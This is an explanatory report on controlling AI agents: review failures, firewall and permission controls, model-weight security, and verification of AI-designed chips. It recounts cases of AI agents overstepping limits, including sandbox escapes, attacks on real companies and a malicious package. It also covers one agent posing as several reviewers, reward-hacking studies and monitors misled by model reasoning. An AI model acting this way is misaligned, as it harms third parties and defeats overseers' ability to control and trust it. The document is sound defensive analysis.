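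AISI did not notice the activity until the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI then searched every run, notified the code-hosting site GitHub, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and inform the users the agents had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the suspicious member of the public was testing the code.

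AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's pursuit of its task. Some task instructions were wrong and left the agent believing that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. The instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but they did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed, as OpenAI (2026) notes. AISI is now building finer network controls and real-time monitoring of tests, and it checks that the intended solution works. It also plans an outside review by METR.

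Specialists disagree about how much the incident reveals about AI. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that the agents were built to find exploits and did what people asked of them, so the phrase "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators did not authorise. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that the people were real. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to use this test to estimate how often agents behave this way in everyday use.

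### Who is behind an approval

That discussion involved three accounts, a proposer, a critic and a supportive reviewer, but the same agent was both proposer and supporter. Activity on an account shows only that a person or an AI had the password. Accounts can also pass from one agent to another. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public.

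The false endorsement failed partly because only the maintainer could approve the change, however many friendly comments it received. An organisation can get the same protection by counting approvals only from a fixed list of people whose identity it has verified. It should also prevent an agent working in an employee's session from approving changes as that employee, for example by requiring the employee to touch a physical security key. A person or agent who receives a notice that a change "has been approved" should check the approval in the system that issued it before acting on it.

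Two approvals are independent only if each reviewer forms a view before seeing the other's, using evidence that did not all come through the change's author. Verifying the reviewers' identities does not ensure this. If two real employees both rely on the agent's explanation, their approvals only repeat the agent's opinion. In the AISI case, the member of the public who ran the code in isolation had reviewed it this way, but the second account had not reviewed anything.

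AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer in this case also had a reason for suspicion that a company's reviewers usually lack, because the change came from strangers. An engineer who has accepted four hundred good changes from a company's own agent is likely to read the next one less suspiciously.

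That kind of trust failed at xz, a widely used open-source tool for compressing files. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 published two releases containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March, before most systems had installed the new versions, while investigating why logins on a test machine had become slightly slow. By then Jia Tan could approve their own changes, so a reviewer's refusal could no longer help. Giving someone the right to approve changes therefore needs stricter review than the changes themselves. Freund's discovery also depended on evidence from outside the project, namely how the software behaved on his own machine.

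### How review fails, and how the failure shows

In most failures of review, the reviewers are real and well-meaning, but they gradually stop reviewing. This has four common causes when an AI writes the changes, and a manager can find signs of each in ordinary records.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | Changes per reviewer rise, and more of them take effect with no human review | Limit how many changes an agent may have waiting |
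| Habitual approval | Approvals come within seconds and without comments | Stop asking about harmless actions, and test reviewers with planted faults |
| Reliance on the AI's own summary | Reviewers' comments repeat the summary's wording | Show the exact difference first and the summary afterwards |
| AI reviewers that share the author's faults | The AI reviewers all miss the same planted faults | Use a different model, hide earlier verdicts, and keep a person in the review |

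*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run evidence on the volume of changes to review. It covers 802 developers at one software company and about 196,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI. They had roughly done so after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes. The monthly number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share examined by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. Because there were more changes and humans reviewed a smaller share of them, roughly nine times as many changes a month went without human review as before.

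The reviews that people still did also became less thorough. He and colleagues distinguish reviews in which a human wrote a comment from silent approvals. The share of changes that received a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. This suggests that people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and handle extra changes by approving them without comment.

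The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. The company's defenders could fairly cite this as evidence about ordinary bugs, because a bug bothers someone, who then fixes it. But an overly broad permission bothers nobody, so it would not appear in either measure. That kind of fault matters when an AI's limits depend on configuration.

The volume of AI-written changes is also concentrated in a few accounts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady throughout. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For accounts that ran fleets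 of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. A company-wide average can therefore look healthy even when most changes from a handful of accounts go unreviewed, so a manager should list review rates by account.

Habitual approval is easiest to see in the permission requests that coding agents make before they run a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of habit by itself, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About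 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used these figures to argue for replacing most of the requests with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake, so engineers guarding their own systems might do better. These caveats cast less doubt on the decline over a session, because it was measured by comparing testers under the same conditions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

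People do reject proposals when they are large enough to think about. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections surely concern taste or efficiency rather than safety. Even so, a team will probably get more real decisions from its reviewers by asking them to approve one plan instead of fifty commands. The reviewers then have to check that the commands stayed within the plan.

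Reviewers also increasingly see a change through an AI's account of it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the surveyed developers used AI to understand the changes they reviewed or to guide their review. This can help with a long and unfamiliar change. It weakens the review if the explanation comes from the model that wrote the change, because a mistaken belief behind the change will usually turn up in the explanation as well. (The same difficulty arises when an AI helps write the evidence for releasing a new model.)

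Anthropic shows its automated checker what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but none of the agent's messages, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. When Anthropic tried including those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the checker did worse at catching agents that overstepped. Human reviewers can copy the method by reading the request and the exact changes, writing down what they think the changes do, and only then opening the agent's explanation. The checker still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. People make this mistake too, which is another reason to tie each approval to one version of one change.

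### When agents review or copy other agents

An AI reviewer can be very good at spotting a fault and still fail to keep it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could report the fault or accept the failure. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, those that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated once they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 94% cheated after seeing this, compared with 4% of agents that could see only honest work.

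Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record. They had learned how to pass from these earlier cheats, even though nearly all were labeled "rejected". In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

A team should therefore keep rejected changes available to investigators but out of the material that agents work from. Starting a fresh agent also seems to help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The wording of instructions also matters. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when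 told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions left that sentence out and the record was empty, four of 68 agents in a team cheated. Many companies include a similar sentence in their guidance to agents.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every problem had the same kind of fault, so the reviewer's near-perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle a permission that is slightly too broad. Vaid did not test whether a reviewing agent becomes more lenient after seeing another reviewer's approval. Acceptance strongly affected the agents writing the code, so it would be sensible to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer until someone has tested this.

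### Amazon's dispute over sign-off

Amazon's retail site suffered four serious failures in one week in March 2026, and the company's response shows how hard it is to write a rule for "AI-assisted" changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes. Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

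Internal documents complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a draft prepared for a meeting about the failures listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, in which two people must review each change and engineers must use a documentation and approval tool. The two accounts may be compatible if the stricter rule applied to every change on those systems, whether or not AI was used to write it.

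It is also better to require a second review based on the importance of the system, because then nobody has to decide whether a change was AI-assisted. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes depends on someone declaring the assistance, and the engineer with the outdated wiki advice may not have thought of the change as AI-assisted. The largest failure in NDTV's account, with 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. An extra reviewer can't catch a change that never reaches review, so the system has to block it, as NIST's control for high-impact systems requires. Amazon had a related problem in December 2025, when it blamed misconfigured access controls for an interruption to one of its cloud services. It then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

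### Measuring reviewers with planted faults

A team can measure how well its reviews work by planting harmless faults among the real changes. Someone outside the reviewing group might add an exception for an address that no machine uses, a permission for an account that doesn't exist, or a description that omits one of the changed lines. A separate safeguard must stop these from taking effect even if every reviewer approves them. Anthropic's test is a good example to follow because only the text on the screen changed and approving it ran nothing dangerous. Reviewers should know that some changes are planted, but not which ones, and should learn soon after each decision whether that change was planted.

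Suppose reviewers working alone miss 12 of 60 planted faults. The miss rate m is 12/60, or 20%. If two reviewers judge each change independently, the chance that both miss a fault is

m × m = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Now suppose the second reviewer simply follows the first half the time and judges independently the other half. When following, the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed. The chance that both miss becomes

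(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 4%) = 12%

Out of 1,000 faulty changes, one reviewer would let 200 through, and two independent reviewers would let 40 through. If one of the two often copies the other's decision, they would let 120 through. Copying therefore removes half the benefit of adding a second reviewer, and the approval records look the same whether or not it happens.

Reviewers can also miss the same faults without copying each other. Suppose everyone catches the easy half of the faults, and each reviewer misses 40% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 20%, but two reviewers working separately will both miss 40% × 40%, or 16%, of the hard faults, which is 8% of the total. Anthropic's test shows something similar with people and an automated checker. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through, but would have caught about 16 if its misses had been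 unrelated to people's.

To measure how independent its two reviewers are, a team can give each of them the same planted faults separately and count the faults that both miss. It should then repeat the test under normal working conditions, where the second reviewer can see the first one's approval. Among 60 faults, a 4% rate would produce two or three double misses and a 12% rate about seven. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so the team should combine several rounds before drawing conclusions. Even the original 12 misses out of 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 32%.

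A perfect score needs the same caution. Reviewers who miss 5% of faults still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching all 60, so a team with no misses could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of faults, so a team would need about 300 planted faults without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%. Staged testing may catch some of what reviewers let through, though it is better at finding changes that break something than permissions that are too broad.

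These figures apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. When a real fault gets past review and turns up later, the team should plant a harmless copy of it in the next round.

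## Controlling changes to infrastructure and firewalls

Reviewers can only judge changes that are submitted to them. If an agent's account can edit the firewall directly, or if someone left the firewall open by mistake months ago, reviewers have no proposal to read. The systems themselves therefore have to block some changes, and someone has to keep checking that the settings in force are the ones people approved.

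### Nothing inside a boundary may change it

The most important rule is that nothing running inside a boundary may change that boundary, whether it is a firewall, a sandbox or any other limit on what an agent can reach. If an agent has administrator rights on a server and the firewall is a program on that server, the agent can switch the firewall off. If the firewall is a separate device, and the accounts that manage it don't work from that server, the agent can only ask someone to change it.

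A boundary usually depends on other things, so applying the rule takes some thought. Many companies keep their firewall rules in a file and have a program copy them to the network. An agent can open the firewall without touching the file if it can edit that program or create accounts with more permissions than its own. A security team can work backwards from each boundary, listing what could alter it and then what could alter those things, until the list contains nothing the agent can change.

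An engineer can still make the change on the agent's advice, but it then has to go through review. The rule also can't make up for flaws in the boundary itself, which an agent can exploit without anyone's permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the OpenAI models that reached the company Hugging Face that July got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

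The drawback is that agents can't repair their own connections. An agent that could have fixed a network fault overnight has to wait for a person to do it. The company also has to maintain separate accounts and machines for managing its boundaries.

### Four sets of tests that were not sealed

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that models in some of its tests had internet access, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without it. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find hidden information. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, and says that neither company knew the machines were online. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards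 against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released products.

The case that worries Anthropic most involved Mythos 5. The model reached the internet early and spent most of its session trying to publish a malicious software package in a public registry, at one point looking for money to buy a phone number it needed to register. When it succeeded, 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The registry removed the package within an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated.

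Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and took user records. In the run Anthropic examined most closely, it also deleted a user account and stopped only when it lost access.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete replica. It later corrected this mistake and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. This makes the case less encouraging than it looked in July, when it seemed the most encouraging of the cases.

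The fourth case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abort the task because it could no longer finish. The abort command failed because of a second misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It also looked elsewhere and broke into an outside organisation's machine, where it changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model reached its text limit.

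### How Anthropic found them and changed its reading

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access, and had found three of the cases by 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

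The office of US Rep. Casar later asked Anthropic in a letter whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, because the first search had relied on an AI agent for speed and missed a batch of transcripts that had also been online. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then examined. Anthropic reports that it found the same four cases and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out milder cases, and Claude did not examine the 98% of transcripts that the initial scan left unflagged.

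In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed what was in their instructions. By September it no longer held that view, and it now also blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a task. The company admits that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said.

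The evidence for the change comes largely from replaying the transcripts. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the model acknowledged more often that it might be real but acted almost the same way. It stopped publishing the package by its original route only when the transcript stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. The model's talk of a simulation would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

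Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Written instructions are therefore a poor substitute for a closed firewall, especially since some of these runs involved more than 30 hours of active work.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so someone responsible for a network can draw the same practical conclusion from either reading. The revised reading matters more for deciding how much to trust the models after a boundary has failed.

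Anthropic tested whether newer models would do the same by building a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and that nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear limits. It also notes that the newer models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

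A companion test may be more relevant to an ordinary company. Its tasks covered software engineering, data work and system operations, and a model could not finish them without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. Anthropic had announced the agreement by early September, with an initial term of eight weeks and an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the detailed public account still comes from Anthropic, whose models were involved.

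### Permissions, and the Kiro outage

Least privilege limits what can go wrong when an agent misjudges its situation. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security. (Gekker works for Irregular, the firm that built the tests in Anthropic's incidents.) Narrow permissions can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's engineers note that a company can deploy an agent that can only read a database far more broadly than one that can write to systems customers use.

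Many agents use an engineer's permissions, and a disputed incident at Amazon shows why that is risky. In December 2025, a service in Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted, reportedly for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership had set an 80% weekly target for use of the tool.

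Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. In a statement that The Stack quotes, the company says the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

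The two accounts of the December event could both be true. Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper's version doesn't rule out an overly broad role. An agent that works through an engineer's role can use every permission the role grants, including ones the engineer never uses and may have forgotten. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, though most people would probably have paused first. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which should help, but The Stack points out that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

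It is safer to give each agent its own account. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes accounts that have a single purpose, only the permissions for that purpose, and no human identity attached. This also fixes part of the problem with logs, because the agent's actions appear under its own name. The drawback is that someone has to work out what permissions the agent needs at the start of each project. They will get it wrong at first, and the agent will stop halfway through a job because it lacks a permission. An administrator may be tempted to end the interruptions by granting a broad role "for now", but should treat any such grant as a change to the boundary.

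Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake of this kind lasts. A credential, such as a password or a digital key, proves an account's identity to a system. If it expires after an hour, a copy that someone leaves in an old file soon becomes useless. But long jobs may fail when their credentials expire, and an outage of the service that issues new ones can halt the whole company. Automatic renewal prevents the failed jobs but can make a one-hour credential permanent in practice, so the issuing service should check that the task is still open before each renewal.

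### Outbound traffic, reviewed files and drift

Most firewalls guard mainly against incoming traffic, but containing an agent requires restricting outgoing traffic. Under a default-deny rule, a machine can't open a connection to anything unless someone has approved that destination. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to let the test environment connect, by default, only to the service that runs the model, and to keep the keys to that service outside the environment. The instructions should also tell the model "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming, as the old ones did, that it has no access. If the firewall turns out to be open, that claim would be false and give the model a reason to doubt what it sees, while the instruction would still make sense.

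Default-deny is the most disruptive of these controls, because modern software constantly downloads other software, and staff must request each new component and wait for it. In April 2026, Anthropic began a hardening effort that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The effort still missed the evaluations, especially those run by other firms. An organisation can reduce the waiting by keeping an internal copy of commonly used packages, so that most machines never need an outside connection.

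The list of approved destinations, like every other network setting, should be in a file that people review, and a program outside the agent's reach should apply it, so that nobody edits the live firewall by hand. In addition to human review, Anthropic has a Claude model check proposed changes to such files for mismatches between their stated purpose and their actual effects. This process slows engineers down, since a fix that took one minute now takes an hour. In an internal note about the retail outages that Roytburg describes, Amazon's head of e-commerce infrastructure called the extra steps planned for its most critical systems "controlled friction". Engineers also need a way to bypass the process in emergencies, commonly a sealed account that a person can use at any time and that alerts the security team as soon as anyone opens it. Any change made that way should expire within a day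 unless somebody submits it for review.

Live settings can still depart from the approved file, a problem engineers call configuration drift. For example, someone may use the emergency account and forget to undo their changes, or a software update may restore an old default. A drift checker regularly compares the live settings with the approved file. It can raise an alert or restore the approved settings automatically. Restoring is faster but may undo an emergency repair, so a team might have the checker close unapproved firewall openings automatically and send only alerts for everything else. The checker has to run outside the boundary it checks. It will miss an opening that appears and disappears between two checks unless it also reads the log of changes.

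Comparing the live settings with the approved file would not necessarily have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. If two companies misunderstand each other about what a test needs, the approved file can contain the same mistake. Trying the connection is more reliable. Before an exercise starts, a small program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and the exercise goes ahead only if the attempt fails. Anthropic now expects its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Inside the company, automatic tests check that new infrastructure code hasn't connected machines that are supposed to be kept apart. Such tests take minutes to run, but somebody has to write one for each network restriction, and they cover only the routes that the test writers thought of.

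### Guarding the weights

Model weights need stricter limits than other files because a developer can't take back a copy. Anthropic says it protects the weights with more than 100 security controls. Its April 2026 risk update lists the ten most notable, which fall into four groups.

| What the controls limit | Anthropic's controls |
|---|---|
| Who can get in | A second employee approves access to weights; staff log in with hardware security keys; privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour |
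| Which machines they can use | Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights; only approved software runs on employees' devices; sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved network locations |
| Where data can go | Caps on the rate at which data leaves; blocks on storing weights outside the company's cloud perimeter; separation between more and less sensitive networks |
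| What staff will notice | Central collection of logs, with automatic alerts for unusual activity |

The cap on outgoing data works because weights are so large. Take a model of two terabytes, an invented but plausible size. At one gigabit per second, copying it takes about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes more than 18 days, which gives someone a fair chance to notice. The cap also shows how often a drift checker needs to run. If an unauthorised opening lasts until the next check, the most that can leave is

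B × T

where B is the cap and T is the time between checks. At one gigabit per second, hourly checks limit the loss to 450 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the model. With nightly checks, five complete copies could leave. A team that can't check more often can lower the cap, though its own engineers will then wait days to move a model to a new datacentre unless they have a separate, approved route.

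A cap on outbound data does not stop small transfers such as a password or a command to a machine elsewhere, which take a fraction of a second. It also does not affect a rogue internal deployment, because those copies of the model never cross the outer boundary.

The standard behind these controls covers most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can mount novel attacks. Anthropic counts any insider as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An agent working on those systems would therefore count. Anthropic also says it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists the same ten controls and withholds caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. An outsider can't tell from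 the list how much protection each control would provide, though there are good reasons not to publish weaknesses.

### A request to open the firewall

In this invented case, an agent that tests a company's billing software reports that 40 tests are failing because the test machines can't download current tax rates. It recommends letting those machines connect to any website. An engineer is convinced and submits the request. The reviewer asks five questions.

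- **What do the tests need to reach?** One file on a tax authority's website, which changes monthly.
- **What else is on the machines?** A copy of last year's customer records, which makes the tests realistic.
- **Who else could use the opening?** Every program on 12 machines, including two other agents.
- **Why is the traffic blocked?** The security team blocked it when the customer records arrived.
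- **Has anyone confirmed the diagnosis?** The engineer has not. The reviewer reads the firewall's own log and finds blocked connections to the tax authority from 38 of the 40 tests. The other two are failing for some different reason.

The request gets the maximum score of 6 on the register of changes because it would connect customer data to the internet, so a senior person would have to approve it. The reviewer suggests a smaller change, in which a separate machine that holds no customer data downloads the file and puts it on an internal server that the test machines already use. The test machines can read the file there but not change it.

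| | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines connect | 12 test machines | One download machine |
| To where | Any website | The tax authority's site |
| Customer data within reach | Last year's records | None |
| Duration | No end date | 30 days, from 2 to 31 March |
| Score | 6 | 2 |

Setting up the download machine takes the engineer half a day, while the original rule would have taken five minutes. But the change now needs only one qualified reviewer and no executive approval.

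On the afternoon of 2 March, a colleague who did not write the rule checks it. The download machine should reach the tax authority but not two other websites. A test machine should reach none of the three. The drift checker should show that the live settings match the newly approved file, and that the file differs from the previous version by one rule. The colleague also checks whether the 38 tests now pass. If they don't, the diagnosis was wrong and the rule should be removed.

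The rule expires at the end of 31 March unless its owner requests a renewal and gives a reason. The next morning, the colleague checks that the connection now fails from the download machine, because a rule can be removed from the file but remain on the firewall. If the team renews the rule twice, the need is probably permanent, and it makes more sense to approve a standing rule for that one machine and review it once a year than to keep granting extensions without reading the requests.

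## Checking chip and firmware designs that an AI helped make

Engineers can't remove a circuit from a finished chip the way they can quickly remove a bad firewall rule. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong, because a lookup table in the chip lacked a few entries. Intel couldn't repair the chips it had already sold, so it offered replacements, which cost about $475 million.

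Sandboxes, software firewalls and logs all depend on the processor, which keeps one program from reading another's memory. If the circuit that separates programs is faulty, even flawless software can fail to contain an agent. AI developers now use their own models to design chips that later models will run on. OpenAI has done this for its Jalapeño chip and Google for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to start designing chips too, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

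### From specification to firmware

A chip begins as a written specification of what it must do. People usually write the specification, but some now leave nearly all the later work to AI. The startup Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that two people had written the specification for Redwood, a chip for running AI models, and that an AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. Another startup, Verkor, gave its AI agent a specification of only 219 words. According to devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt*, the agent took 12 hours to produce a complete processor layout for a simulated manufacturing process, with roughly the performance of a cheap Intel chip from 2010. A specification this short leaves most decisions to the agent, although this agent also relied on RISC-V, a long, public standard for the instructions a processor must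 carry out.

Designers next write a circuit description in a language such as Verilog, and software converts it into a network of logic gates, a step called synthesis. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had rewritten part of a TPU's description to remove "unnecessary bits" from an arithmetic circuit, and that the change was going into an upcoming chip. Google now uses the agent regularly on its next TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes one of the agent's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. A reviewer can't judge a counterintuitive circuit well by reading it, so its safety depends heavily on the formal checks.

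OpenAI began using its model GPT-4o on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that its models' changes made two of the chip's main computing units about 13% and 10% smaller. AMD has included some of the models' changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture.

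It is less clear how much freedom the models had. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that engineers supplied components they had already optimised, and the model searched for better parameters. The changes that 凤凰网 describes go further. They include rearranging the steps in a calculation, which needs more checking than a new parameter value.

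Layout determines where each part of the circuit goes on the chip. The Stack explains that Google's AlphaChip starts with a blank grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward if the finished layout is good. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the company has used it for three generations of TPUs. According to The Decoder, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks on one generation and 25 on a later one, where the wiring was 6.2% shorter than in layouts by human experts. AlphaChip's task is to position the parts, not to change what they compute, so engineers can extract the circuit from the finished layout and compare it with the approved one.

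Sending the final design to the factory is called tape-out. AI has a smaller role in manufacturing than in design, though Google DeepMind mentions that the company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up simulations of the process that prints circuits onto silicon.

The finished device also needs firmware, the stored software that starts and controls it. According to *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026), Redwood's AI system wrote both the firmware and the circuit description. Redwood is still a prototype running on a reprogrammable chip, so its designers can correct mistakes that would be permanent in a chip manufactured from the design.

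Companies have published much more about what AI saved than about how people checked its work. Google required AlphaEvolve's rewrite to pass "robust verification methods". The AlphaEvolve technical paper adds that TPU designers validated the change and that the synthesis software had independently found the same saving. OpenAI's engineers confirmed their models' improvements while testing the first Jalapeño chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with shortening the design and verification cycle, but doesn't explain who ran the final checks or how independent they were of the design team.

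### Proving that two circuits behave alike

Suppose an AI rewrites a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion of them a second would take about 585 years. Formal equivalence checking replaces these trials with a proof. Let R(x) be the result that the approved reference circuit gives for an input x, and N(x) the result from the new circuit. The checker joins the two into a larger circuit with a single output, D(x), which is 0 if the results match and 1 if they differ. It then tries to prove that

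D(x) = 0 for every permitted input x

If the circuits differ, the checker produces an input that shows the difference, and an engineer can examine it. The checker may also run out of time, which often happens with multipliers. A team should treat a timeout as a failed check, even if millions of ordinary tests have passed.

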